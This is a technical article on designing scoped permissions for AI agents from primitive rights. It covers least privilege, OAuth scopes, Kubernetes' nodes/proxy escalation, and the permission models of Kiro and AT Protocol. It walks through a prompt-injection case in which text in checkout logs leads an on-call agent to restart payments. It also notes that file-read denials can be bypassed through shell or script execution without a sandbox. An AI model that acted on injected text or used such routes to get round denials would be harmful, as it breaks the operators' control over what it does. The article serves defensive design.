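# Composable capabilities in agent authorisation: building scoped permissions from primitive rights

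## Background: rights, capabilities and the on-call agent

A composable capability is a named permission built from smaller permissions. For example, an administrator who wants a program to investigate faults can combine the rights to read logs and monitor performance metrics into a capability called `observe`, then grant them together. Operating systems, databases and cloud platforms have grouped permissions this way for decades. The technique has a new use with AI agents, which choose their own actions as they work, so someone has to decide in advance which actions the surrounding software will allow.

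A primitive right is the smallest permission a system checks separately. It allows one action on one kind of resource, such as reading a service's logs. A composite capability, or composite, is a named group of primitive rights, other composites, or both. A grant is the set of rights an agent receives, together with their limits on resource and time. A company uses an on-call agent to respond to problems with its online services, alongside or instead of an engineer. Every log the agent reads and every service it restarts must fall under a grant.

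### How an agent acts, and how text can misdirect it

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a host program connects it to tools, which are functions such as a database query, a web request or a command on a server. The host adds a description of each tool to the model's input. The model then outputs a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, the host runs the tool, and the result is added to the model's input, where it influences the next request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop in a review of 89 sources. It defines a tool invocation as any request from the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something, so fetching a log needs permission just as restarting a server does. The review also cites a survey of public repositories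 for the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for connecting models to tools), which found 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026.

The logging service receives a request and a credential, but none of the model's reasoning. The credential is typically a secret key or a token that the host holds and attaches to the request. Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation decides whether that caller may perform the requested action, so an agent can pass authentication and still lack authority for the call. The distinction nearly vanishes with a fixed API key, the crudest credential, because anyone who holds the key can use it and the service cannot tell the intended agent from a compromised one.

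The model reads tool results as text in the same stream as its instructions. Anyone who can place text where an agent will read it can therefore try to give it orders, an attack called prompt injection. Logs are an easy place to do this. Suppose the checkout service logs whatever customers type into the delivery-note field, and a customer types that the payments service is at fault and needs an immediate restart. If the model takes this for an instruction, the customer can trigger the restart without stealing a password, because the host sends the request with a valid credential and the payments service correctly finds that the agent holds the right.

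This is a case of the confused deputy, an old problem in computer security in which an intermediary uses its own legitimate authority for someone who has none. For this reason, Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a way to bypass authorisation, whereas much previous work treated it as a weakness of the model. They note that a tool is both something the agent needs permission to use and a source of unvetted text. Their example is an email inbox, which the agent may read and strangers may write to. The review draws its evidence from earlier studies in which injected text changed whether applications called outside services or disclosed data. Success rates differ between models and defences, but a grant has to remain safe even when an attack succeeds.

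Prompt instructions do not solve this problem. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a design proposal on the blog of the network company Cloudflare, observes that teams commonly tell the model things like "do not access production". Such instructions influence what a model does, but an attacker can also put text into the model's input that argues against them. Silverlock therefore puts enforcement outside the model, in the host program that runs the tool calls and in the network that carries the traffic. The same controls also catch unsafe actions that a model produces with no attacker involved. Surapani and colleagues do not assume that models are malicious, but they similarly treat a model's decision to call a tool as a proposal, which another component then allows or refuses.

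### Three meanings of "capability"

The word "capability" is a nuisance in this area, since writers use it for at least three different things.

In research on AI models, a capability is something a model can do, such as write working code or find a flaw in a program. Evaluators measure capabilities with tests, and administrators can't grant or revoke them on a settings page.

Operating-system researchers use "capability" to mean an object that carries authority. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter's right to access the object it names. The ticket identifies one object and the rights on it, and the system stops programs from making their own tickets. Opening a file on a Unix-like system works roughly like this. The operating system checks once whether the program may have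 the file, then returns a small number that points to an entry in a table the program cannot edit. The program then presents the number each time it uses the file, and the entry determines what it may do. The main alternative is an access control list, where each object has a list of the users or programs that may access it, and a guard compares the caller's identity with the list.

In an agent's settings, a capability is a named permission, such as `observe` or `service.restart`. Anyone can type the string `observe`, so the system has to look up whether an administrator granted that permission to this agent and which rights it stands for. Linux capabilities are closer to these named permissions than to unforgeable tokens, because they don't refer to particular objects. For example, a Linux process with the capability `CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE` may listen on any network port numbered below 1024.

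Even careful authors mix these meanings. Surapani and colleagues use "capabilities" for the tools themselves and, elsewhere in the same review, for unforgeable references. When Silverlock recommends making an agent's capability smaller, the advice is to reduce what the agent may do, which leaves the model's skill unchanged. A model may write excellent shell commands without having permission to run them, and an agent may have the right to restart a service even though its model has a poor grasp of when restarting helps. From here on, "capability" means a named permission unless otherwise stated.

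### Least privilege, roles, scopes and tokens

The standard advice on how much permission to give, the principle of least privilege, comes from the same 1975 paper. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that restricting a program's rights limits the damage it can do through an accident or error. They added that it also reduces unintended interactions among privileged programs and leaves fewer programs to audit when investigating the misuse of a right.

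Two of their related principles are fail-safe defaults and complete mediation. Under fail-safe defaults, a program has no access until a rule grants it, so a forgotten case results in a refusal, which people notice quickly. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, and systems should be wary of relying on remembered results because the authority behind them may have changed. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all these principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that violates one deserves a careful second look.

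The word "job" in the definition of least privilege is hard to interpret. Organisations have mostly read it as a person's occupation and built roles, which are named sets of permissions that go with job functions. Saltzer and Schroeder give an airline as an example of differing authority: a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply, while a flight boarding agent can also print the full passenger list for his flights. An administrator who works with roles assigns each employee to one role instead of granting permissions one by one, so a change of department means changing one assignment. A role can also include the permissions of another, an arrangement engineers call a role hierarchy. Programs can hold roles too, usually through a service account, an identity for software that runs without a person logged in.

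OAuth deals with a different situation, in which an application needs to use somebody's account but should not have their password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the draft that would replace the current version of the standard, describes how an application can get limited access to a protected resource, either for the resource's owner or on the application's own behalf. The application asks an authorisation server for access, and usually the owner approves. The server then issues an access token, which the application presents to the service that holds the data. The token represents what the owner granted, including its scope and duration, according to *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, published by the internet standards body IETF. Many of these tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anybody who has a copy.

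A scope is the permission string that the application requests and the token carries. In OAuth, a request lists scopes as case-sensitive strings separated by spaces, such as `logs.read metrics.stream` (wording corrected in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, 2021). The service defines what each string covers, so a scope can name a primitive right or a large composite, and the string does not show which. Ordinary scopes also omit many limits on use. Surapani and colleagues note that `email.send` specifies no recipient and no limit on content, and that `files.read` does not specify which documents the task concerns, how many times the agent may read them, or that permission ends when the task does.

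### The on-call agent's rights

The company in the example runs 20 online services, among them checkout, payments and search. It grants rights service by service, so the right to read checkout's logs gives no access to those of payments. Seven primitive rights exist:

| Primitive right | What it permits on one service |
|---|---|
| `logs.read` | Read the service's logs |
| `metrics.stream` | Receive live performance figures, such as response times |
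| `deployments.read` | See which versions of the service went live, and when |
| `config.read` | Read the service's settings |
| `service.restart` | Stop the service and start it again |
| `status.post` | Post to the service's public status page |
| `shell.exec` | Run commands on the service's machines |

The company has also defined three composites:

- `observe` = {`logs.read`, `metrics.stream`}
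- `diagnose` = `observe` + {`deployments.read`, `config.read`}
- `respond` = `diagnose` + {`service.restart`, `status.post`}

The composite `observe` expands to two primitive rights, `diagnose` to four and `respond` to six. The seventh right, `shell.exec`, initially belongs to no composite, so an agent can receive it only if an administrator grants it by name.

One evening the checkout service becomes slow, and an engineer asks the agent to find out why. The agent needs checkout's metrics to see when the slowdown began (`metrics.stream`), its logs to see what the service was doing at the time (`logs.read`), and its deployment history to see whether a new version went live just before (`deployments.read`). With seven rights and 20 services, the company could grant 140 pairs of right and service, and this task needs three of them.

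None of the composites matches the task. On checkout, `observe` does not include access to the deployment history. `diagnose` does, but it also includes `config.read`, which the task does not need. A right that is granted but not needed for the task is a surplus right. This one matters because settings files sometimes contain passwords.

### Why role-sized permissions fit agents badly

An extra right or two on one service would be tolerable for the sake of convenience, but giving the agent a role creates a much larger surplus, since a role has to cover everything its holder might do. Later the same night, the agent may have to restart search after search runs out of memory, which takes `logs.read`, `metrics.stream` and `service.restart` on search. It may then have to announce a payments outage, which takes `status.post` on payments and perhaps nothing else. Each task needs few rights, and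 the sets of rights hardly overlap. A role that covers all these tasks for whichever service breaks next is `respond` on all 20 services, or 120 pairs of right and service, of which 117 are surplus during the checkout investigation.

A human on-call engineer may well hold just as much access, and companies accept this. Silverlock gives several reasons why the arrangement works poorly for agents. An engineer's duties change slowly enough for an organisation to review permissions every quarter, whereas an agent moves to a new task within minutes. Service accounts are no better a model, because they often have long-lived keys with broad scopes. After the task ends, the key remains in memory, logs or configuration, where a thief can reuse it. An agent with a database connection and a route to the internet can also read a table and send it away before controls tuned for human behaviour have reacted.

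Surapani and colleagues also note that an agent is harder to predict than a conventional service account. A service account runs a stable program against resources chosen beforehand, so an administrator can read the program and list the rights it uses. An agent chooses among tools while it runs, partly based on what earlier tools returned. Its reach can also expand with no change to its code. If an administrator approves an agent to read a calendar and someone later connects an email tool, the agent can do things the administrator did not consider when approving it.

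In the delivery-note attack, an agent that holds `respond` on every service can restart payments on a stranger's suggestion. If the agent holds only the three rights for the checkout task, the system blocks the restart even if the model requests it. However, the attack can still mislead the model under the smaller grant. The agent could report to the engineer that payments is to blame, and the engineer might restart it by hand.

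Fitting grants to tasks takes effort, and Silverlock concedes that this has always been the difficulty with least privilege. Someone has to decide what "least" means for each task, policy owners may grant too much to avoid support tickets, and nobody can tune permissions by hand for every run of a large population of short-lived agents. Without composites, an administrator would have to consider all 140 pairs each time the on-call agent got a new task. Granting `diagnose` on checkout takes only two words, though in this case it includes one right the task doesn't need.

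## Primitive rights: how small a permission has to be

A composite permission is only as narrow as the rights it contains. If `metrics.stream` also let an agent run commands, `observe` would too, and an administrator reading its two-item definition couldn't tell. So the company needs to know what each of its seven rights permits before grouping them.

### Action, resource and limits

A primitive right usually has limits as well as an action and a resource. For example, the company could restrict `logs.read` on checkout to the error log, to the last two hours of entries, or to the duration of one investigation.

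AT Protocol's *Permissions* describes a notation that can express most of these parts. AT Protocol is the standard behind the social network Bluesky, and its permissions control what an app may do with a user's account. The string `repo:app.example.post?action=delete` lets an app delete a user's posts but not write or edit them. `repo` is the kind of resource (the user's public records), `app.example.post` limits the permission to one type of record, and `delete` is the action. A permission to upload files can specify file types, and a permission to call outside services can specify which service receives the call, known as the audience. An app can request one kind of call to any service, or every kind of call to one service, but no single permission covers every call to every service.

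Leaving out a limit has different effects for different resources. An app that requests `repo:app.example.post` with no action may create, update and delete posts, but one that requests `account:email` with no action may only read the address. Only the read default is in the spirit of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. Because the defaults differ, a reviewer has to know the rule for each resource to tell what a short string covers.

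According to *Permissions*, a rule in Amazon's coding agent Kiro has a capability such as `shell`, patterns that a command or file path must match, optional exceptions, and an outcome such as block, ask the user, or allow. One sample rule allows `npm *` but excludes `npm publish*`, so it lets the agent install JavaScript packages and run tests without asking, but not publish a package.

Neither notation includes an expiry time. In OAuth the duration is attached to the access token, and in Kiro the user chooses whether a saved approval ends with the session or persists in a file. Time limits therefore tend to be set in the grant, and a reviewer who reads only the list of rights won't see them.

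### Tests for a primitive right

A permission works as a primitive right if the system checks it separately, it has one kind of effect, and holding it does not grant another right.

A system can define a permission separately and still fail to check it everywhere. Kubernetes, software for running programs across a cluster of machines, runs them in isolated containers grouped into pods. According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, a pod's logs are a subresource with their own address, so an administrator can let someone see a pod without letting them read its logs. A bug report in Red Hat's issue tracker describes a failure to enforce this distinction in the logging software for OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes. The software ran a query that appeared to check access to a pod's logs but didn't. People who had the right to see pods but not logs could then read all the logs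 in a web viewer, although the command line and the main console correctly refused them.

Deciding what counts as one effect takes some judgement. It depends on the result the holder can bring about, regardless of how many steps the operation involves. For example, `service.restart` stops a service and then starts it, but it is safer as a single right because the system ensures that the start follows the stop. If it were split into `service.stop` and `service.start`, an agent would need both rights to restart anything, and could then stop the payments service and leave it down.

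Some rights let their holders get other rights. Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC* warns administrators about two such Kubernetes permissions, `escalate` and `bind`. Roughly, `escalate` lets its holder write roles with more permissions than the holder has, and `bind` lets its holder assign such roles. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* advises against giving the service accounts of ordinary programs any rights that carry this risk. In the on-call company, `shell.exec` is the clearest example. An agent that can run commands on checkout's machines can probably read the logs and settings there and stop the service, so a grant that lists only this right has a footprint close to the whole table.

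It is acceptable for one permission to include another if the designers declare it and both apply to the same resource. In AT Protocol, for example, permission to manage an email address includes permission to read it, as people would expect.

### Monitoring tools and `nodes/proxy`

The Kubernetes permission `nodes/proxy`, which users routinely gave to monitoring tools, failed these tests for years. Each machine in a cluster, called a node, runs a program called the kubelet, which manages the containers there. Other programs can use the kubelet's web interface to list pods, read metrics and logs, and run commands inside containers. The kubelet maps each request's path to a permission and checks with the cluster's central server whether the caller holds it. Many paths mapped to `nodes/proxy`. *KEP-2862* (2024), the Kubernetes design document for the fix, points out that a tool needed the same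 permission to check the kubelet's health as to run arbitrary code in a container.

Monitoring tools ended up with the `nodes/proxy` permission partly because of an earlier security improvement. Kubelets used to offer pod lists and health status on a separate port that required no login. Kubernetes now disables that port by default, and many tool makers switched to the main port, where listing pods required `nodes/proxy`. A log collector that needed to list the pods on its node therefore received enough authority to take over all of them.

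The announcement of the repair by Kubernetes suggests that reading metrics required `nodes/proxy` as well. This seems to be wrong, or at least loosely put. The design document lists separate permissions for metrics, logs, stats and machine specifications that existed before the repair, and Kubernetes' *Kubelet authentication/authorization*, the reference page on the subject, agrees. The repair added permissions for pod lists, health and the kubelet's own settings:

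| Request to the kubelet | Permission before the repair | Permission since the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | `nodes/metrics` | `nodes/metrics` |
| Resource statistics | `nodes/stats` | `nodes/stats` |
| Logs under the `/logs` path | `nodes/log` | `nodes/log` |
| List of pods | `nodes/proxy` | `nodes/pods` or `nodes/proxy` |
| Health status | `nodes/proxy` | `nodes/healthz` or `nodes/proxy` |
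| Kubelet settings | `nodes/proxy` | `nodes/configz` or `nodes/proxy` |
| Running commands in containers | `nodes/proxy` | `nodes/proxy` |

The announcement compares two roles for a monitoring tool, where `get` is the Kubernetes term for reading:

- **Old role:** `get` on `nodes/proxy`
- **New role:** `get` on `nodes/metrics` and `nodes/stats`

A tool with the new role can read metrics and stats but can't run commands. However, the role contains none of the permissions that the repair added, so according to the design document, an administrator could have written it before the repair. The repair helps tools that also list pods, because they can now hold `nodes/pods` instead of `nodes/proxy`.

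The old role allows only reading, but in early 2026 security researchers showed that `get` on `nodes/proxy` was enough by itself to run commands in containers. Kubernetes reports that dozens of widely deployed installation packages carry this risk by default.

Suppose the on-call company runs its services on Kubernetes and implemented `metrics.stream` with the old role. The agent would hold `observe` on checkout, which is defined as two reading rights on one service, but it could run commands in any container on the same node, including payments containers. Redefining `observe` would not help unless the company removed `metrics.stream` from it, because the excess authority is inside that primitive right.

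### Why the repair left old grants as broad as before

Kubernetes introduced the new permissions as an option in version 1.32, turned them on by default in 1.33, and made them permanent in 1.36, released in April 2026. When a tool asks for a pod list, the kubelet now checks for `nodes/pods` first. If the tool doesn't hold it, the kubelet accepts `nodes/proxy` instead.

The second check exists because one design goal was to keep upgrades from breaking working tools. It also means that upgrading removes no existing permissions. A tool with `nodes/proxy` fails the narrow check but passes the broad one, so it can still run commands. Its authority shrinks only when an administrator rewrites its role, and administrators have little reason to do that while a monitoring tool is working.

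In a cluster that mixes old and new nodes, kubelets that lack the feature accept only `nodes/proxy` for a pod list, so a tool that lists pods on every node needs this broad permission until the administrator has upgraded every node. The Kubernetes project expects the makers of monitoring tools to change their default roles over time. It also suggests that policy software could reject new grants of `nodes/proxy`, and that the project may eventually deprecate the permission for monitoring.

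The designers deliberately kept some operations under one permission. `nodes/proxy` still covers running a command in a container, attaching to a running container, and a few similar operations. According to Kubernetes, the designers couldn't think of a case in which holding one of these was acceptable but holding the others too would make things worse. An attacker who can already run commands gains little from another way to do it.

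A permission is worth splitting if somebody should hold one half without the other. The company has good reason to separate `logs.read` from `config.read`, because the checkout investigation needs logs but not settings. It would gain nothing from separate rights to read the morning's logs and the afternoon's, since a time limit handles that restriction better.

### Rights per tool and rights per effect

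The software that hosts an AI agent can attach permissions either to tools or to what the tools do. Early versions of Kiro attached them to tools. To keep the agent away from `.env` files, which often hold passwords, a user had to write the same denial for every tool that could read a file. If the user forgot a tool, the agent could still read the files through it, as Kiro's *Capability-based permissions* explains. In Kiro 1.0, one denial of `fs_read` covers every tool that reads files, and it should also cover any that Kiro adds later.

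Kiro's command-line program has made the same change, and the Kiro migration guide tells users to allow for the broader reach of the new rules. A rule that once restricted a single search tool might, after conversion, also stop the agent from opening the files. The user will quickly notice this nuisance, whereas a forgotten tool under the old system could go unnoticed until the agent used it.

Per-tool permissions can also allow too much. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to answer a product inquiry. The agent requests permission to search files for prices, and the user, tired of prompts, chooses "Always Allow". Later the agent uses the same tool to search the user's whole home directory. The host allows this because the user approved the tool, and it has no record that the approval was for a sales folder.

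Li and colleagues built ConLeash, which describes each call by where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and which effects the call has. The possible effects are reading, writing, deleting, executing code and spawning processes. A call goes ahead without a prompt if all four parts fall within something the user has approved. For example, approval to read inside the sales folder doesn't cover reading the home directory or deleting a file in the sales folder.

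In tests on 984 recorded sequences of tool calls, ConLeash let through 98.3% of harmless calls without a prompt and caught 99.4% of those that went beyond the user's approval. On 50 sessions with real agents, it caught 278 of 291 such calls. These results are encouraging, but the 984 sequences come from Li and colleagues' own benchmark. ConLeash also depends on labelling each call correctly. It uses fixed signatures for familiar tools and a language model for unfamiliar ones. If the model labels a deletion as a read, strict rules can't correct the mistake. Docker's agent software also relies on correct labels, since it labels a call as safe if the tool has a read-only annotation.

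Labelling is hardest for external tools. Kiro and Cursor, another coding agent, both let users set read and write rules by file path. But for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, both match rules against server and tool names, which brings back the problem that per-effect rights were meant to solve.

General-purpose commands are another weak point. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies a read denial to its built-in file tools and to shell commands it recognises, such as `cat`, which prints a file. The denial does not stop a Python script from opening the file, because the command that starts the script need not mention the file. Anthropic recommends a sandbox for this case, in which the operating system blocks the file for every process the agent starts. Kiro's local sandbox similarly applies the `fs_read` rules to shell commands. Without a sandbox, an agent that is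 denied `fs_read` but allowed `shell` can still read the denied files through shell commands.

### When reading gives more than information

Designers tend to treat reading as safe. Kubernetes picked pod lists, health and settings for separate permissions because they are read-only, and by default Kiro lets its agent read any file in the workspace without asking. This is reasonable for most files, but anyone who reads a password gains whatever access it gives. Trend Micro makes this point about the secrets stored in a Kubernetes cluster, which an attacker could use to get further into the cluster or into outside systems.

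The surplus right in the checkout investigation, `config.read`, is risky because checkout's settings may include the password to the payments database. An agent that reads the password could then log in to that database if it has a network route there, although nobody granted it any right on payments. The database checks the password, not the grant. A time limit on `config.read` doesn't help much, because the password keeps working after the grant ends, until someone changes it.

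Logs can contain credentials too. A developer chasing a bug might make checkout log every incoming request in full, including the tokens that keep customers logged in. Anyone with `logs.read` could then impersonate customers, even though no permission has changed. Whether a right to read brings other rights with it therefore depends on what the resource currently contains, which a review of the permission list alone won't show.

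Some coding agents have special rules for files that are likely to hold credentials. Kilo prompts the user before reading a `.env` file even if the user has approved all reads, and the Kiro manual includes a sample rule that denies reads of `.env` files and of `.pem` files, a common format for cryptographic keys. These rules match file names, so they miss a password in an ordinary log. The on-call company would do better to move passwords out of the settings files into a separate store with its own right, `secrets.read`, and to strip tokens from log entries before saving them. `config.read` and `logs.read` would then permit roughly what their names describe.

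### The cost of cutting finely

Adding `secrets.read` gives the company eight rights and 160 pairs of right and service. Separating error logs from access logs would raise this to nine rights and 180 pairs, before any limits on path or time. Each split is sensible, but few administrators would read the full list.

The designers of AT Protocol found that even an ordinary full-featured app needs dozens or even hundreds of separate permissions, and they thought people were unlikely to review such a list carefully. Developers also found the lists tedious to write and maintain. Asking about each small permission separately is no better, and can lead people to grant very broad ones. Li and colleagues describe "consent fatigue", in which people who see too many prompts start to click "Allow" by reflex or grant a blanket permission to make the prompts stop.

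Software can check long lists of rights much more easily than people can review them. The Kubernetes project estimated that the extra check for the new kubelet permissions could double the number of permission queries, but considered this acceptable because the kubelet caches recent answers. People can therefore approve larger sets of rights under names they recognise, while software checks each right individually. AT Protocol lets developers publish such named sets, and the on-call company has `observe`. When an administrator approves `observe`, the system still checks `logs.read` and `metrics.stream` separately on every call.

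## How a named composite is defined and expanded

Before the software can check each right in `diagnose`, it has to expand the name into the primitive rights it stands for. It replaces the name with the members in the composite's definition, then does the same for any composites among those members, until only primitive rights are left. The on-call company's three composites are simple enough to expand by eye. The expansion rules start to matter when definitions contain limits or exceptions, or when the company creates rights that nobody had in mind when writing the definitions.

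### Composites as a graph

The definitions form a directed graph, which is a set of points with arrows between them. Each composite and each primitive right is a point, and an arrow runs from a composite to everything its definition lists. Primitive rights have no outgoing arrows, so they are the end points. The on-call company's graph has ten points and eight arrows:

| Composite | Its arrows lead to |
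|---|---|
| `observe` | `logs.read`, `metrics.stream` |
| `diagnose` | `observe`, `deployments.read`, `config.read` |
| `respond` | `diagnose`, `service.restart`, `status.post` |

A composite stands for all the primitive rights in its definition, including those in any composites it contains. For example, `respond` includes `diagnose`, which includes `observe`, which includes `logs.read`. `respond` therefore includes access to logs, although its own definition never mentions them. No composite in this example includes `shell.exec`.

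An agent can receive the same right by more than one route. If the company added a composite `watch-release` = {`deployments.read`, `metrics.stream`}, an agent with both `observe` and `watch-release` would receive `metrics.stream` from each. It would hold the right only once, unless the two routes had different limits, which creates a separate problem.

A named composite can include a right for only some services. Suppose customers read the status pages of only checkout, payments and search. The company could include `status.post` in `respond` for those three services alone. An administrator who granted `respond` on an internal service would then grant five rights instead of six.

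### Expansion step by step

The software can expand a grant as follows:

1. Start with the composite that the grant names and the services that the grant covers.
2. Take each member of the composite in turn. Keep only the services that the member's own limit also allows.
3. If the member is a primitive right, output it once for each remaining service. If it is a composite, go back to step 2 with that composite and the remaining services.
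4. If a composite turns up that is already on the current route, reject the definitions, because they contain a cycle.
5. Combine the output of all the routes and drop duplicates.
6. Remove every pair of right and service that a denial covers.

In symbols, let $E(x, S)$ be the expansion of $x$ on a set of services $S$, and let $L_{c,m}$ be the limit on the arrow from composite $c$ to its member $m$. For a primitive right $p$ and a composite $c$:

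$$E(p, S) = \{(p, s) : s \in S\}$$

$$E(c, S) = \bigcup_{m \in c} E(m,\, S \cap L_{c,m})$$

If $D$ is the set of denied pairs, the agent ends up with $E(c, S) \setminus D$, the expansion minus the denials.

To expand `diagnose` on checkout, the software first expands `observe`, which it includes, into `logs.read` and `metrics.stream`. It then adds `deployments.read` and `config.read`, for a total of four pairs of right and service. Expanding `respond` on all 20 services gives six rights on each, or 120 pairs. Limiting `status.post` to three services would reduce the total to 5 × 20 + 3 = 103, and also denying `service.restart` on payments would reduce it to 102.

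Limits along a route can only remove services, and the order in which they are applied does not matter. The software can therefore expand `respond` once for all services, save the result, and filter it for each new grant. Saving results avoids repeated work, because the number of routes can grow much faster than the number of composites. With 40 composites in 20 layers of two, where each composite includes both composites in the layer below, more than half a million routes lead from each top composite to the bottom layer. Software that saves results still expands each composite only once.

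Cycles usually come from a well-meant edit. Suppose an engineer decides that everyone who can observe a service should also be able to diagnose it, and adds `diagnose` to `observe`. Since `diagnose` already includes `observe`, naive software would expand the two names forever. Software that stops at the repeated name and returns every right it has reached would be worse in a way, because `observe` and `diagnose` would then mean the same four rights, and every holder of `observe` could read settings files. It is better to reject the edit when the engineer tries to save it. If the check ran only when rights were granted, an agent might be unable to get its rights during an outage.

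Step 4 checks only the current route because a composite can safely appear on two separate routes. Software that rejected every repeated name would reject valid definitions.

### What happens when the catalogue grows

Expansion combines routes by union, keeping whatever appears in at least one of them, and applies limits by intersection, keeping only what appears on both sides. Many systems also let people define a composite by exclusion, as everything except the listed rights.

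These operators can produce identical lists today and different ones next month. Since `respond` contains every primitive right but `shell.exec`, an administrator could define a composite as "everything except `shell.exec`" and get exactly the same six rights. Now suppose the company introduces `secrets.read`, the separate right for passwords. On a single service, the count changes like this:

| Definition | Rights before | Rights after |
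|---|---|---|
| `respond`, built by union | 6 | 6 |
| Everything except `shell.exec` | 6 | 7 |
| Everything except `shell.exec`, intersected with `diagnose` | 4 | 4 |
| Everything except `shell.exec`, with `config.read` denied | 5 | 6 |

A composite defined as a union gains a right only when somebody adds it to the definition, whereas one defined by exclusion, as every right except those listed, includes a new right such as `secrets.read` as soon as it exists, without an edit or review. An agent with the exclusion can therefore still read the passwords that `secrets.read` was meant to protect, which is the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults.

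The intersection with `diagnose` limits the agent to rights that `diagnose` contains, whatever happens to the exclusion. A company could use a list of the rights it allows any agent to hold as this cap. If an engineer then added a right to `respond`, agents would not get it until someone also added it to the cap. This extra step would delay access to a right that is needed, but it would give a second person a chance to object.

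The same distinction applies when the number of services grows. A grant of `respond` that lists 20 services by name stays at 120 pairs when the company launches a twenty-first, but a grant that covers "all services" grows to 126.

### Why denials should always win

Excluding a right from a composite affects only that composite. An agent that holds "everything except `shell.exec`" can still receive `shell.exec` from another grant. A denial applies to the agent's combined rights, so no other grant can restore what it removes.

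Denying a right that a composite includes only works if the software applies denials last. If it removed `config.read` while expanding `diagnose` and then added the rights from another composite, the second composite could bring `config.read` back. The software also has to expand any composite named in a denial. If an administrator denies `observe` to an agent that holds `diagnose`, and the software only compares names, it finds no match and the agent can still read logs. Expanding `observe` gives `logs.read` and `metrics.stream`, which the software can then remove.

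When denials always override permissions, the order of the rules doesn't affect the result. Suppose one team writes a rule that allows `respond` on every service, and another team writes a rule that denies `service.restart` on payments. Some systems apply the first rule that matches, so the agent can restart payments only if the allowing rule comes first, which may depend on which team's file the software loaded first. If denials always override permissions, the software takes the union of everything the rules allow and subtracts the union of everything they deny. Neither union depends on the order of the rules, so the result doesn't either. A reviewer can read one denial and know that it holds without reading the other files.

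The drawback is that nobody can write an exception to someone else's denial. If the payments team wants one particular agent to restart payments, it has to change the denial itself.

Denials also share a weakness with exclusions, as the last row of the table shows: a denial of `config.read` doesn't cover `secrets.read`. But a denial can itself be defined by exclusion, and then it covers new rights automatically. "Deny everything except `diagnose`" leaves the agent only the intersection of its grants and `diagnose`. "Everything except" is therefore safe in a denial, though it remains risky in a rule that allows, where new rights would be granted automatically.

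### Role hierarchies

Hierarchical role-based access control is the oldest widespread version of this graph. A US standard from 2004 treats it as an extension of plain roles. A senior role $x$ inherits all the permissions of a junior role $y$, written $x \geq y$. If the on-call company's composites were roles, they would satisfy `respond` ≥ `diagnose` ≥ `observe`. The hierarchy is a partial order, so some pairs of roles may have no ranking. For example, a role with only `status.post` would be neither senior nor junior to `observe`. It also rules out cycles, because two different roles can't each be senior to the other.

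"Senior" refers only to permissions, although the word can lead people to copy the organisation chart. The head of engineering outranks the on-call engineer but rarely needs to restart payments. A hierarchy that follows rank would give the people at the top, and any agents acting for them, many rights they don't use.

A senior role inherits every right of its junior roles and can't exclude any of them. Suppose the company wants an agent that can restart services but not read their settings. The agent's role can't be senior to `diagnose`, which contains `config.read`, so an administrator would have to build it from `observe` and add `deployments.read`, `service.restart` and `status.post` separately. This is tolerable for one missing right, but each new combination of rights needs its own role.

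Resources are a bigger problem for plain roles. If a role's permissions specify the service, `diagnose` on checkout and `diagnose` on search are separate roles, and the company's three composites become 60 roles for 20 services. Critics call this "role explosion". The on-call company avoids it by leaving services out of most definitions and naming them in the grant.

### Kiro's built-in groups

Kiro has a much flatter graph. It has twelve capabilities, including `fs_read`, `fs_write`, `shell`, `web_fetch` and `mcp` (tools connected through the Model Context Protocol). Above them are three groups, called meta-capabilities:

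- `filesystem` covers `fs_read` and `fs_write`.
- `builtin` covers all the built-in tools.
- `all` covers everything.

`filesystem` is a short list, so its definition shows what it contains. The other two each describe a category. On an ordinary reading of "everything", `all` would include any capability that Kiro adds in a later version, so a user who allows or denies `all` would also be allowing or denying capabilities that don't exist yet.

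Each Kiro rule has one of three effects, from most to least restrictive: deny, ask or allow. Rules can come from Kiro, a company's administrators, the user, the workspace, the agent's configuration or the current session. The most restrictive matching rule applies, whatever its source. Suppose a user allows `git *`, an administrator requires a prompt for `git push*`, and the workspace denies `git push --force*`. The agent can run `git status` freely, has to ask before an ordinary push, and can't run `git push --force`, even though the user's rule matches all three commands. Because the strictest effect always applies, the order in which rules are checked doesn't change the result, so the earlier argument about denials also holds for three effects.

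Kiro's fixed rules and the administrators' rules can only deny or ask, so administrators can tighten what users allow but can't loosen it. Workspace rules can also allow, but Kiro stores them in the user's own folder, outside the project's repository. A downloaded project therefore can't include a workspace rule file that allows its commands.

When no rules exist, the agent may read workspace files and run read-only `git` commands, and Kiro asks the user about everything else. This default has to stay outside the ranking, because as an "ask" rule it would override every "allow", and users could never approve anything permanently.

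The ranking also makes some mistakes hard to undo. If a user accidentally clicks "always deny" for a command, a later rule allowing it has no effect until the user finds and deletes the denial. People will probably notice this quickly, since the agent stops working. Mistakes are harder to notice in a rule that allows everything except certain commands, because a dangerous command that its author didn't think of runs without a prompt.

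### Permission sets in AT Protocol

In the role hierarchy and in Kiro, the people who define a group of permissions belong to the organisation that relies on it, or supply that organisation's software. On AT Protocol, anyone can publish a kind of record or service, and other developers' apps can then ask users for access to it, so the protocol has to handle groups that strangers define. Its composites, called permission sets, appeared in late 2025 and have since been the recommended way for apps to manage permissions, according to AT Protocol's *Scope Builder*.

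A permission set is a published file with a name, a list of permissions, and normally a title and a short explanation for users. Its name is a reversed internet domain with further parts added, so the owner of `example.app` can publish `app.example.authFull`. AT Protocol's *Permission Requests* explains that, by convention, the prefix `auth` in the last part marks a permission set. An app requests the set by putting `include:` before its name. The authorisation server fetches the file, checks that it is authentic, and expands it.

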